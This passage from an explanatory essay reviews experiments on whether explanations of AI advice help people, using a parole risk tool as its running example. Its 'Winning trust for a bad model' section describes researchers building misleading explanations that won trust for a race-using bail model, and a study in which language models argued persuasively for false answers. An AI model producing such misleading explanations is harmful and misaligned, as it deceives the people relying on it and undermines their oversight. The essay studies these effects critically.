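
Neither study tested the effect of being heard. Binns and colleagues dropped a standard survey question about whether people had been able to express their views, partly because it made little sense for an imaginary decision by a computer. A proper test would give some people a hearing, some an explanation, some both and some neither. If the procedural-justice account is right, the offer of a review at the end of the board's letter might matter more to the prisoner than the percentages above it.

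It isn't always good for people to accept a decision, though. If a clerk has wrongly recorded a revocation, a prisoner who calmly accepts being denied parole is worse off than one who complains.

### People who use the advice

An official who uses a tool needs to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that errors were sometimes harder to notice with a model that anyone can read than with an opaque one.

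In one experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most of them had help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, like the parole tool, with either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, but the apartments and the predicted prices were the same for everyone.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-feature model with hidden weights. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result.

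The researchers suspected that the weights were distracting people from the odd apartment, and two more experiments supported this. In one, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. The other included a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

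These results do not refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, because a statistician can spend much longer looking for faults in a formula than someone paid $2.50 to estimate apartment prices. But a commissioner who carefully adds up 1.5, 0.8 and −0.6 might forget to ask about something the formula leaves out, such as the applicant's near-blindness.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people and AI systems do better together than either does alone. The study's 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right.

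People with the AI's help did better than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer. For the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

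Later experiments mostly had similar results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people given the advice alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people who had only the advice. Where Haag judged the risk of bias to be low, the benefit was just 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For counterfactual explanations, which are close to what the CJEU suggested for people like CK, the result was −0.02. But these experiments tested people using advice, not people contesting a decision, so the result is no reason to leave counterfactual explanations out of refusal letters.

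Explanations written by language models are easier to read than charts, but they don't seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

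People who read the neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw the predictions alone, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, but that difference could be due to chance.

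Most participants in these experiments were paid to take part online. Parole commissioners have more experience and more responsibility, so they might use explanations better. But Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and a parole board never learns whether it was right to refuse someone.

### Winning trust for a bad model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built an untrustworthy model. It predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and it used race and gender. They had first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students overwhelmingly rejected race and gender, and most often chose earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

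The researchers then showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust it enough to put it into use:

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

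The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are very large. The most popular explanation left out the two facts the students objected to and featured two facts the model did not use.

All three explanations nevertheless gave the same predictions as the model for at least 97% of defendants. Facts about defendants tend to be correlated, so rules that use different facts can make the same predictions, as the three formulas for the invented records did. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the explanations still misled them.

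Letting people ask questions may help. Six other students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone who can choose what to ask is harder to mislead than someone who reads a single prepared explanation.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for answers to scientific reasoning questions and often persuaded people to accept false ones. People were better at resisting a bad model, though still far from perfect, if outside feedback had shown them how accurate it had been. Even when people realised a model was unreliable, they could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

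### What a rise in trust is worth

Suppose a vendor reports that 80% of commissioners trusted its tool after reading an explanation, up from 50% before. That rise is evidence that the tool is good only if a bad tool's explanation would have been less likely to produce it.

The effect on decisions depends on how good the tool is. Imagine that an explanation makes officials follow a tool's yes-or-no advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, they make 7 more correct decisions and 3 more mistakes, a net gain of 4. If it is right in only 40, they make 4 more correct decisions and 6 more mistakes, a net loss of 2. In general,

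change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

where p is the tool's accuracy and d is the increase in how often people follow it. The officials' trust could rise by the same amount in both places.

Even with the better tool, the explanation has only made officials more obedient, and an order to follow the tool would do the same. Bansal and colleagues noticed this pattern in earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI system's help. The AI system alone was right 87% of the time. (Louisiana has in effect ordered its board to obey TIGER's moderate and high ratings, which avoids the problem of officials ignoring the tool but also means that nobody can correct it.)

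Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. If every study had compared two equal groups, the correlation would equal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, over four times the effect on performance that Haag found. The studies vary too much for an exact comparison, but explanations seem to affect how much people trust advice more than how well they use it.

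In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who reported more trust were more willing to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but also more likely to give up their own right answers when it was wrong.

More trust can help when people wrongly distrust a good tool. Participants in the apartment experiments would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had accepted the model's prices. But an agency with a good tool that people distrust could publish the tool's error rates. Unlike a reassuring explanation, honest error rates look different for a good tool and a bad one, so trust based on them is more likely to be warranted.

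### When explanations expose mistakes

The best reply to this argument is that an explanation can give people something to check, as well as reassure them. If it helps them reject more bad advice while still accepting good advice, their trust will depend on the quality of the advice.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports this result for LSAT questions:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
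|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures are consistent only if the AI answered correctly 60% of the time (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5). People who read the language model's explanations therefore did considerably better than if they had copied its answers. The statistics suggest that fewer than 100 people took part, so the test needs repeating, especially because Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit from human-written explanations of LSAT questions.

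Still, the difference from Marusich and colleagues' results has a plausible cause. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow an argument and find the step that fails. But nobody can check from a student's record whether the student will pass, so an explanation of a prediction about the student may sound sensible even if the prediction is wrong.

Evidence from outside an explanation can help people judge it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system's help. Explanations did not make them rely more on its wrong answers, and they often used the outside evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to read the explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to read the evidence.

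Showing people arguments for more than one answer may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some people saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. When the model's own guess was wrong, they were more accurate than people who had not seen the arguments. This result was exploratory and came from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve, since people who doubt an answer may still not know the right one.

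A reliable warning that advice may be wrong is sometimes more useful than an explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 people advice from five AI systems. Four of the systems were equally accurate, at 66%, but they differed in how reliably they reported higher confidence when they were right. Users benefited more from the systems that did this better, and their accuracy after advice ranged from 67% to 78% across the four. Users of the fifth system also reached 78%, although it was right only 55% of the time. A parole tool that flagged its most uncertain estimates could help in the same way, provided its developers had checked that those estimates were less accurate.

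A board could combine several of these ideas. Commissioners would write down their own estimate before seeing the score, a step that improved people's corrections in the apartment experiment. They would then see the score, a note of anything unusual about the applicant, the best arguments for and against release, and a page reference for every fact. This would help them catch mistakes in a file, but not a wrong weight in the formula.
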